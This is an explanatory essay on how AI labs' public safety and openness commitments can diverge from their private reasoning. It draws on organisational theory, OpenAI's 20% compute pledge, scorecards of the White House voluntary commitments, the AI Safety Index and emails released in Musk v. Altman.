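# When an AI Lab's Public Commitments Drift Away from Its Private Reasoning

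## What it means for public commitments and private reasoning to come apart

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publicly promise to share their research, to test dangerous models before releasing them, or to put a public purpose ahead of profit. Regulators, employees, donors and customers rely on these promises, though many of them are voluntary. Sometimes the people who run a lab tell each other something different in private.

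A hypothetical lab, Larkfield, announces that it will publish all its research because science moves faster in the open, and eight researchers turn down better-paid jobs to join. Three weeks before the announcement, the chief executive had emailed the two other founders that the lab would stop publishing once it had something worth copying, and both had agreed. Larkfield publishes everything for two years and then stops. A journalist who compares the promise with the lab's conduct will conclude that the problem began in the third year, but the email shows that it began before the promise was made.

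Larkfield's announcement is a *public commitment*, a statement that tells outsiders what a lab will or will not do, and which they may rely on. The email is part of the lab's *private reasoning*, the aims, doubts and plans that its decision-makers express to each other or record for themselves. The line about science moving faster is the *stated rationale*, the reason a lab gives in public for a commitment or for changing one. A *gap* is any mismatch between a commitment or its stated rationale and the private reasoning, and Larkfield had one from the first day. *Non-compliance* means failing to do what a commitment says, whatever the reasoning behind it. Larkfield's began only when the papers stopped. *Drift* is a gap that grows over time, because the reasoning changes while the public text does not, or because people in the lab quietly reinterpret the text. There was no drift at Larkfield,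 because its leaders had the same plan all along.

An engineer's worried message is evidence about a lab, but it shows a gap between the lab's public commitments and its private reasoning only if the lab's decision-makers share the worry or act on it.

### Four kinds of gap

Small changes to the Larkfield story give four different gaps:

- *A promise never meant.* The leaders promise to publish, having already agreed to stop.
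- *A promise that outlived its reasons.* The leaders mean it, find two years later that they need investors who want secrecy, and leave the promise on the website.
- *A reinterpreted promise.* Larkfield still "publishes its research", but "research" has come to mean a short summary with the method left out.
- *A promise kept for other reasons.* Larkfield publishes everything because papers are its cheapest way to recruit, and nobody in charge cares much about open science.

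Outsiders may be unable to tell a promise the lab never meant from one it meant but whose reasons no longer hold. Only dated private documents can show which it is. When a lab keeps a promise for reasons other than those it gave, outsiders get what they were promised, but they will predict the lab's behaviour badly. Once Larkfield can recruit without papers, it will stop publishing them, and people who believed its talk about open science will have had no warning.

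A lab can comply with its public commitments even when its private reasoning doesn't match them. Larkfield complied perfectly for two years and had such a gap the whole time. A lab can also fail to comply without any gap. For example, it might promise test results within thirty days of each release, with everyone there meaning it, but release them on day fifty because the testing team underestimated the job.

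So scoring a lab's conduct cannot establish what its leaders intended. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen AI companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023. Scores for public reporting ranged from 14% to 100%, with an average of 64%. These scores are consistent with the lowest-scoring company having been sincere and the highest-scoring one insincere.

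### Why gaps arise without bad faith

Some gaps between a lab's public commitments and its private reasoning are lies. But sociologists and economists have studied mismatches between words and deeds for half a century, and much of what they found can be explained without anyone lying.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan observed in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt departments, policies and programs partly because society expects them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. When a general rule fits a particular case badly and wastes time, managers could refuse it, admit that it does not work, or promise reform, but each of those endangers the support the rule brings. Many settle for *decoupling*: they keep the formal policy for outsiders while daily practice follows other rules. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look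 closely at their work. Goals become vague, inspection becomes a ceremony, and nobody gathers the figures that would show failure (Meyer and Rowan mention hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates). The arrangement lasts because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job, a confidence that Meyer and Rowan called "in no way fraudulent".

This could happen in a lab where a policy team writes the safety rules, an engineering team trains the models, and each assumes in good faith that the other is handling safety. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, applies the same idea to ethics principles and points to the usual pressures: speed to market, profit, and performance metrics that leave out ethics.

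*We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a claim by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that labs have often not applied safeguards to the models they run internally. This may be a current example of decoupling, depending on what the labs' published rules cover. If a lab's rules cover internal use, its practice doesn't match its policy. If they cover only released models, the lab has broken no commitment, and the complaint is that it promised too little.

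Decoupling can also occur when an organization follows its policies. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review by the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, reconsiders the concept for a world in which outsiders press organizations to do what their policies say. Under that pressure, an organization may carry out a policy faithfully even though the policy does little to achieve its goal. For example, a lab could run every test on its list, and an inspector would find it fully compliant, long after the tests had stopped measuring the danger.

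Meyer and Rowan mostly describe rules that conflict with the work. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish management scholar, was more interested in audiences that conflict with each other. *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (Brunsson, 1986) describes a town whose voters wanted many large investments when it could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, with a school at the top, and campaigned on building it soon. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last, and the budget left it out. The town built a new town hall that year. Each group of voters had received something, whether talk, a formal decision or a building. "Organized hypocrisy" refers to spreading contradictory answers across these different outputs.

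Brunsson added that no individual has to be inconsistent for this to happen, since different groups can talk, decide and build. His account of budgeting illustrates this better than the school story, in which the same politicians reversed themselves. In budgeting, some officials argue for spending and others try to limit it, the decision is a compromise, and the people who carry it out depart from it again. A lab can contradict itself in the same way, even if everyone is sincere, when its policy staff describe caution to legislators while its sales staff describe growth to customers.

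Two more of Brunsson's ideas bear on drift. The first, which he called legitimation, is that leaders sometimes adopt a decision that describes what staff have already done. A lab does this when it rewrites its rules to fit what its engineers already do. The second, compensation, is that talk in one direction can make action in the opposite direction easier. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* develops a related concept, "reverse coupling", for actions that counteract ambitious talk and so make up for it. If labs work like this, fervent language about safety is weak evidence of safe conduct, or even evidence against it. It is far from certain that they do, because Brunsson's evidence comes from Swedish local government, where parties are supposed to disagree in public, and a company under one chief executive may behave quite differently.

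Companies have factions, and the balance between them shifts. OpenAI hired hundreds of people after launching ChatGPT in late 2022, many from product, sales and marketing (Fortune, 2024). They joined colleagues who had come from research or safety work when the lab was non-commercial. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* quotes a description of the episode as a power struggle between the company's "two ideological extremes". When one side gains influence, the lab's private reasoning can change a lot without anybody changing their mind, while the text on its website stays the same.

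*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described continuing arguments inside both labs over whether to release, or even train, stronger models. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed for security reasons. The sources' accounts establish that there is dissent, but not that either lab's private reasoning differs from its public commitments, because that depends on what the executives themselves think and plan.

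The last cause would operate even in a lab with no factions, one audience and fixed goals. Suppose Larkfield promises to publish its research. If researchers believe the promise, it attracts people worth 10 to the lab, but publishing their results later helps rivals and loses the lab 4. At first, promising and then publishing is worth 6, compared with 0 for making no promise. Two years later, the researchers have joined and done the work, so Larkfield would lose 4 by publishing and gain nothing. Its leaders would then prefer not to publish, even though their goals haven't changed. If the researchers foresee this, they never join, and Larkfield ends up with 0.

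The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, proved the general point for government policy. Their homely example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it will not pay for levees. People expect that once the houses exist the government will protect them, so they build, and it does. In the two-period version of the model, write S for how well things turn out, x₁ and x₂ for what outsiders do early and late, and π₂ for the later policy. X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which outsiders respond. Someone who chooses π₂ only when the time comes treats x₁ as settled, and so leaves this term out of the calculation:

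(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much the later policy affects earlier behaviour by changing what people expect. The term in brackets is the value of a change in that earlier behaviour. Unless one of the two is zero, the best plan made in advance differs from the plan that looks best at each moment. For Larkfield, the neglected term is the value of the researchers who joined because they expected publication.

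A lab's public commitments and private reasoning can diverge without greed. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. Reputation reduces the problem, since a lab that breaks its word will find it harder to recruit the next year. This effect weakens as the lab depends less on outsiders' goodwill.

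### Where the strain falls

Openness, safety and commercialization are the subjects on which AI labs have promised a good deal early and found the promises expensive later.

A lab with nothing to copy risks little by being open. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself, it wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. A few years later, publishing a paper may help a competitor build the same product or give an attacker a method.

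Labs write safety rules for models that do not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) conceded that the danger levels it had set in advance proved far more ambiguous than it expected. A model could come close to a threshold, and no available test could show whether it had crossed it. Vague rules leave room for reinterpretation, and outsiders can seldom check whether a lab has followed them. This brings such promises closer to what economists call cheap talk, messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify.

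OpenAI's 2015 announcement described a non-profit with no need for financial return. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would take billions of dollars a year. This differs from Kydland and Prescott's case because the leaders describe learning something new. If this account is right, the promise remained in place after the reasons for it no longer held.

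A lab can also use one of the three subjects as an excuse for what it does about another. It can cite safety as its reason to stop publishing when it is worried about competitors. A lab that releases products quickly can argue that it learns how to control them by seeing them used in the world, and The Week attributes roughly that argument to OpenAI. Such a rationale may be sincere, convenient, or both at once for the same person, which is why the private record matters so much.

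### The labs and their documents

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a profit-making subsidiary in 2019. In 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. An unusually large part of OpenAI's private record is public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, sued it. A jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, but the emails were already public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them, including a 2015 message in which Sam Altman proposed that the technology belong to the world through a non-profit and that the staff earn startup-like pay. OpenAI released a selection with its own timeline, and its 2024 account includes a 2016 email about sharing less as the technology advanced. Tech Brew summarised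 another set, which consists of internal memos and the notes of Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The RSP is a safety framework, meaning a lab's published rules for testing its strongest models and for the safeguards required at each level of danger. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the new text with the old one, which contained a commitment to pause development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a changelog going back to the first version, which helps readers date changes.

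Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI appear mostly in comparisons, such as the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades labs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first in the July edition with only a C+. The index's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A weaker promise does not in itself create a gap between a lab's public commitments and its private reasoning, and openly lowering a promise to match the lab's real plans closes such a gap.

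### The order of the work

An investigator looking for a gap starts with the promise's exact words, its date, and whether the lab did what it said. Next, the investigator reconstructs the lab's private reasoning from emails, notes and testimony, often obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Comparing the two records systematically helps the investigator judge whether the lab changed its mind honestly or hid the change. The investigator can then estimate the damage to public trust and to regulators who may have held back a rule because of the promise. All of this informs prevention, which relies on commitment devices, arrangements that penalize a lab for breaking or rewriting a promise or prevent it from doing so, and on audits, in which outsiders with access to internal evidence check whether a lab's statements are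 true.

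## Recording what was promised and checking whether it was done

Before comparing a lab's conduct with its promises, an investigator has to establish what the lab promised. Labs spread their promises over blog posts, policy documents, social media and agreements with governments, and other people repeat them in shorter versions that mean something different. The investigator can collect the promises in a register, a table with a row for each commitment. The register is filled in before the investigator looks at what the lab did, because someone who already knows that a lab fell short will be tempted to read its promise as stricter than it was.

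### What to enter in the register

Each row has eight entries:

- *Exact words.* The investigator copies the whole passage, because the sentence after a promise often qualifies it.
- *Date.* This means the day the lab made the promise and the day it falls due, if there is one.
- *Speaker.* A policy approved by the board carries more weight than a researcher's post on social media.
- *Strength of the verb.* "Will" commits a lab to a result, and "aim to" only to an attempt. When OpenAI wrote in 2015 that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", it promised encouragement, and it could have kept that promise without a single paper appearing.
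- *Trigger.* Some promises apply at once. Others apply only when something happens, such as the release of a model or a test result above a set level.
- *Scope.* This is the set of models, teams or resources that the promise covers.
- *Evidence of fulfilment.* The investigator writes down in advance which figure or document would settle the matter. If nobody can think of one, the promise is close to cheap talk.
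- *Who may revise it.* A promise that the chief executive can rewrite alone is weaker than one that only the board can change.

### Saving copies and comparing versions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, reports that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep in their websites. So the investigator should save a copy of the page on the day of making the entry, and also ask a public archive, such as the Wayback Machine, to store one, because a dated public copy is harder for a lab to dispute than a private one. For private files, a cryptographic hash helps. It is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string.

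The investigator then checks the page at regular intervals, and whenever the lab releases a major model, using software that compares the old and new texts and marks every added or deleted word. Most edits will be trivial. The ones worth recording change a commitment's verb, trigger, scope or deadline, or remove a sentence. If the lab announced the change, the register should cite the announcement. If it didn't, the change is a silent edit, and the register should give the dates of the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new, since the edit happened between them. A changelog like the one in Anthropic's RSP saves much of this work, but Anthropic writes it, so it is worth checking against saved copies.

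Official filings are good material for such comparisons because a company can't edit them on its own website. Fortune (2026) reported that the tax return OpenAI released in November 2025 left the word "safely" out of its mission statement, though earlier returns had included it. A mission statement is too vague for the register, since no evidence would show that OpenAI had fulfilled it. On its own, the deletion could reflect either a change of priorities or a wish to shorten the statement, but it is a reason to check whether more specific promises have changed.

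A small edit to a promise's scope can greatly change what it covers. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House, covering models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", meaning the best models anyone had released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. If a company's models were always a year behind the leaders, the July wording would cover none of its releases, while the September wording would cover nearly every new flagship. An investigator who recorded only "the White House commitments" would not know which test to apply.

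### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made one of the most specific promises in the industry in July 2023. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the company announced a team that would study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips, and it is what AI researchers most often run short of. Here is how the pledge looks in a register:

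| Entry | The 20% pledge |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" |
| Date | July 2023, with the four years ending in July 2027 |
| Speaker | OpenAI, on its own website |
| Verb | "are dedicating", which is stronger than "aim to" |
| Trigger | None, so it applied at once |
| Scope | Compute secured by July 2023, for work on superintelligence alignment |
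| Evidence of fulfilment | The amount secured by July 2023 and the amount since spent on this work; the announcement gave neither |
| Who may revise it | Not stated |

Strictly, OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of "superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Many people remember it as a promise to the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. The popular reading is still a natural one, because the summary at the top of the announcement introduced the new team and then promised the compute to "this effort".

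The wording became less precise within days. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a Twitter post by Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The post leaves out "secured to date", which turned out to matter more than the 20%.

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of a compute budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. One source said nobody had ever told the team how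 to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and several feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But they agreed about the amount, and Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. These accounts are good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the sources described one team's allocation and the pledge covered any team working on the problem.

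In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their wording left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date". OpenAI replied that it was upholding a commitment of at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured", over several years, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. It did not say how much it had used. In a 1 August post reproduced by NDTV, Altman described the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

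OpenAI's reply is right that the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI had explicitly distinguished the new team's work from its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. By August 2024 the pledge covered "safety", which could include testing a chatbot for bias or blocking spam. A register that includes the original wording lets readers quickly see that the promise was reinterpreted.

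### What the pledge was worth

This illustration uses assumed numbers, not OpenAI's. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 equals one year's supply, C. The pledge is then 0.2C in total, or 0.05C a year if spread evenly over four years. That is 5% of the first year's supply, and a shrinking share of each later year's if supply triples annually. The table compares this with two more generous readings of "20%".

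| Year | Supply | Share if OpenAI gives 20% of C in total | Share if it gives 20% of C every year | Share if it gives 20% of each year's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 3C | 1.7% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 9C | 0.6% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 4 | 27C | 0.2% | 0.7% | 20% |
| All four | 40C | 0.2C | 0.8C | 8C |

Someone who heard "20% of compute" would expect 8C, but a literal reading of the announcement gives 0.2C, a fortieth of that. This difference alone could cause a disagreement over whether OpenAI kept its promise.

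Tripling is a realistic assumption. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024, and projected 1.9 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Running a fifth of the 2023 capacity for a year would therefore equal about eight days of running the full 2025 capacity. This estimate is rough because "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger, and because newer chips do more work per watt, which would make it easier to keep. Either way, the four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could probably still meet the literal pledge without much trouble, although the team it was mostly meant for lasted ten months.

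In 2026, OpenAI gave a different 20% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. It expanded its monitoring of its own models and said this took compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored" (inference means running a trained model). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company had not said what share of its total compute it now monitors. Without that share, outsiders can't work out how much compute the monitoring uses, or how far it would go towards meeting the 2023 pledge.

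### Promises with a deadline

A promise with a date is much easier to check. In 2023, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model they released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said this was because the March release was experimental. The card was late if it was due at the first public release, but early if it was due at general availability, which Google announced in June. The 2023 commitment did not define a release precisely enough to settle this.

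At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month xAI published a draft and said that it planned to issue a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published its framework in August. The publication dates are enough to establish the miss. Because xAI said only that it "planned to" issue the revision by then, an investigator should record this as a missed plan, especially now that California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

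### Scoring sixteen companies at once

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* applied a similar method across the industry. It covered 16 companies, the first fifteen signatories and Apple, which joined them in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording taken directly from the commitments, and scored every company on each one, for a total of 480 scores. A company received a 1 if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

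Two of the researchers scored all 480 items independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole group discussed the rest until they agreed. Much of the difficulty came from vague wording. The companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, and the researchers had to decide what would count as doing so. They required a company to identify such a team and to document that it had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection met that standard.

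OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The average is 53% in the paper and 52% in the abstract on the publisher's page. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The researchers suspect that the early signatories, most of whom belong to the forum, already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. Another possible explanation is that these companies publish more about themselves.

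Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. However, the paper's results section gives an average of 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the tables. With so few indicators per commitment, one company's entry can move an average by six points.

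Some high scores also mean less than they appear to. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking, the practice of marking AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them. But the researchers gave full points to the half of the companies that had no models that make images or audio. The other eight averaged 84%. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers had decided to credit a positive step even when a company also did something that undercut it.

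A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public, and a company might protect its weights very well but say nothing about it, perhaps because details would help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this but count silence as a zero anyway, arguing that the companies made these promises publicly, to a government, while declaring their support for transparency. Each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something without helping attackers. The alternative is to take companies at their word, and some judged themselves generously. Meta, for instance, said it had fulfilled its commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave credit only for sharing something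 that was not already public.

This rule makes sense for a scorecard meant to push companies to disclose more. But an investigator needs to distinguish a company that did nothing from one that kept quiet about what it did, and the rule gives both the same score. A register should allow three verdicts: shown to be met, shown to be unmet, and no evidence. The eleven zeros on weight security belong under "no evidence".

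Even a finding that a company kept its commitment can depend on how strictly the commitment is read. In 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, excluded problems with the models themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good* later gave OpenAI full marks for the commitment that covers bounties. OpenAI may have widened the scheme in the meantime, or the researchers may have applied a less strict test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the labs' safety work independently, told Transformer that the language was so loose that a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies". He also thought Microsoft and Meta did not test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta answered that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which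 could be a precursor to self-copying.

Anthropic keeps a public page that lists each of its voluntary commitments and what it has done about it. The researchers praised the page without endorsing every claim on it. If all labs did this, an outside investigator could start from a lab's own list and look for what is missing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and relies more on judgement. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, organised under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used company documents, journalism and test results, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, each weighting the indicators as they thought right. The institute averaged the experts' grades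 for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

The index's tables give OpenAI a C, 0.02 short of a C+, but one sentence in the index gives it a C+. The index has also added two indicators, on serious safety incidents and military use, since the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced on 2 December 2025 in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. A company could therefore have dropped a grade without behaving any worse than before. The institute publishes the index twice a year, so anyone who wants to use these grades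 should check for a winter edition.

For a register, the experts' comments on changed commitments are more useful than the grades. They said that four companies had weakened or abandoned promises to stop development if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with one that depends on competitors. OpenAI's framework now "leaves room for adjustments" to its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta had retreated from its own. All four had also banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. An investigator with saved copies of the old and new texts can check each of these claims without trusting the panel.

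Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Mistral, which ranked last in the index, did not. It told Axios that the index penalises developers who let anyone download their models, that its customers add the safety controls they need, and that having a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns.

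Outsiders also can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or the average of a B and a D, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The institute concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Nor does the index measure whether companies keep their promises. Four of the nine companies have no safety framework to violate, and the panel graded them badly for not having one. OpenAI can score 83% on the White House commitments and still get a C from the institute, because the C reflects what seven experts think it should be doing rather than what it had promised.

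The Future of Life Institute also reports that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Its evidence is that the leaders' reassuring public messages do not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This mismatch between public talk and public conduct gives an investigator grounds to ask for internal documents, but it does not show what the leaders believe.

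### The reasons behind the conduct

Even a well-kept register would leave much about the 20% pledge undecided. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, never returned to work once Altman was back, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over compute. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

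If the five are right, OpenAI's leaders may well have meant the pledge in July 2023 and let it lapse after the balance of power shifted. If the other source is right, nobody may ever have set the compute aside. Or the leaders may have always planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year and never told the team. Under all three explanations, the team asked for chips and the leadership refused, so only internal evidence could show which is right. That evidence includes the compute budget from the summer of 2023, the quarterly allocations that followed, and whatever the executives wrote to each other when they turned the requests down.

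## Finding the private reasoning in emails, notes and testimony

The budgets and messages that would show what happened to the 20% pledge rarely become public. When internal documents do come out, someone has chosen which ones, usually to win an argument. An investigator should find out who chose an email and how it became public before working out what it means.

### How private documents become public

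Discovery in lawsuits produces the most evidence of a lab's private reasoning. Lawyers attach the most useful documents to their filings, so the public sees little beyond the subjects and people in the lawsuit. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, brought out personal notes that Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, kept in the company's early years. The notes were still under seal in January 2026, when the judge quoted parts of them in an order, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Discovery's big advantage over other sources is that both sides hold the documents, so if one side quotes half a sentence, the other can publish the rest.

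Sworn testimony comes from a trial or from a deposition, an interview under oath that lawyers conduct beforehand. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying, which discourages them from inventing facts that an email could disprove. The threat of prosecution does much less to prevent errors caused by faded memories or bias caused by a grudge. The lawyers choose the questions and often which parts of a recorded deposition the jury watches.

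In a leak, an employee decides what to show a journalist, and the journalist decides what to print. Employees who think the company handled a problem well have little reason to call a reporter, so leaks overstate discontent. Readers also tend to see the journalist's paraphrase of a document rather than the document itself.

Departing staff can speak more freely and under their own names. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But people who leave over a disagreement have usually lost the argument, and they don't know what happened after they left. Some have also signed away the right to criticise the company. In a 2025 court brief, twelve former OpenAI employees described a practice of making departing staff sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements.

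When a lab releases its own documents, it draws on the most complete archive, but it chooses what to include after learning what it is accused of. OpenAI has published three such selections about Musk, in March 2024, December 2024 and January 2026. Passages that embarrass the lab are the most valuable evidence in these releases, because the lab had good reason to leave them out.

A large archive is likely to contain a message that sounds damning even if the writer was sincere. If one in every thousand of a sincere leader's messages sounds damning on its own, a leader who has written 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of having written at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one who has written 5,000 has a 99% chance. Opposing lawyers will find such a message, so a single one is weak evidence until the investigator has checked it against the surrounding messages and what the writer did next.

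### Openness: the founding promise and Sutskever's email

When OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015, it said it was a non-profit whose researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish. Its founders had been discussing the limits of openness for months. In June, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that they would keep talking about "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November Altman told him that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. If OpenAI followed that plan, the first recruits' contracts mentioned at least one exception to openness.

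On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI was announced, someone whose name is redacted emailed Musk to argue that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he thought it would make sense to "start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

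This email reads differently depending on how much of it is quoted. When OpenAI quoted it in March 2024, the quotation in the main text of its post began after the safety argument and stopped just before the bracketed remark about recruitment. The post has a footnote, but anyone who skips it learns only that OpenAI meant to share less science while everyone still benefited from AI.

OpenAI wrote the post in response to Musk's accusation that it was abandoning its founding promises. It argued that Musk had understood that the mission did not imply open-sourcing artificial general intelligence, and that the company spreads the benefits in other ways, such as through a free version of its product. Musk's "Yup" is good evidence of what he understood, but not of what researchers or the public understood, since they had only the announcement to rely on.

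Other emails confirm that recruitment mattered. In November 2015 Brockman wrote that the messaging mostly needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote more bluntly in December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." OpenAI needed to offer something besides money. It first offered its founding team $175,000 each, though it added $100,000 the day after the launch, and one candidate in early 2016 was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook.

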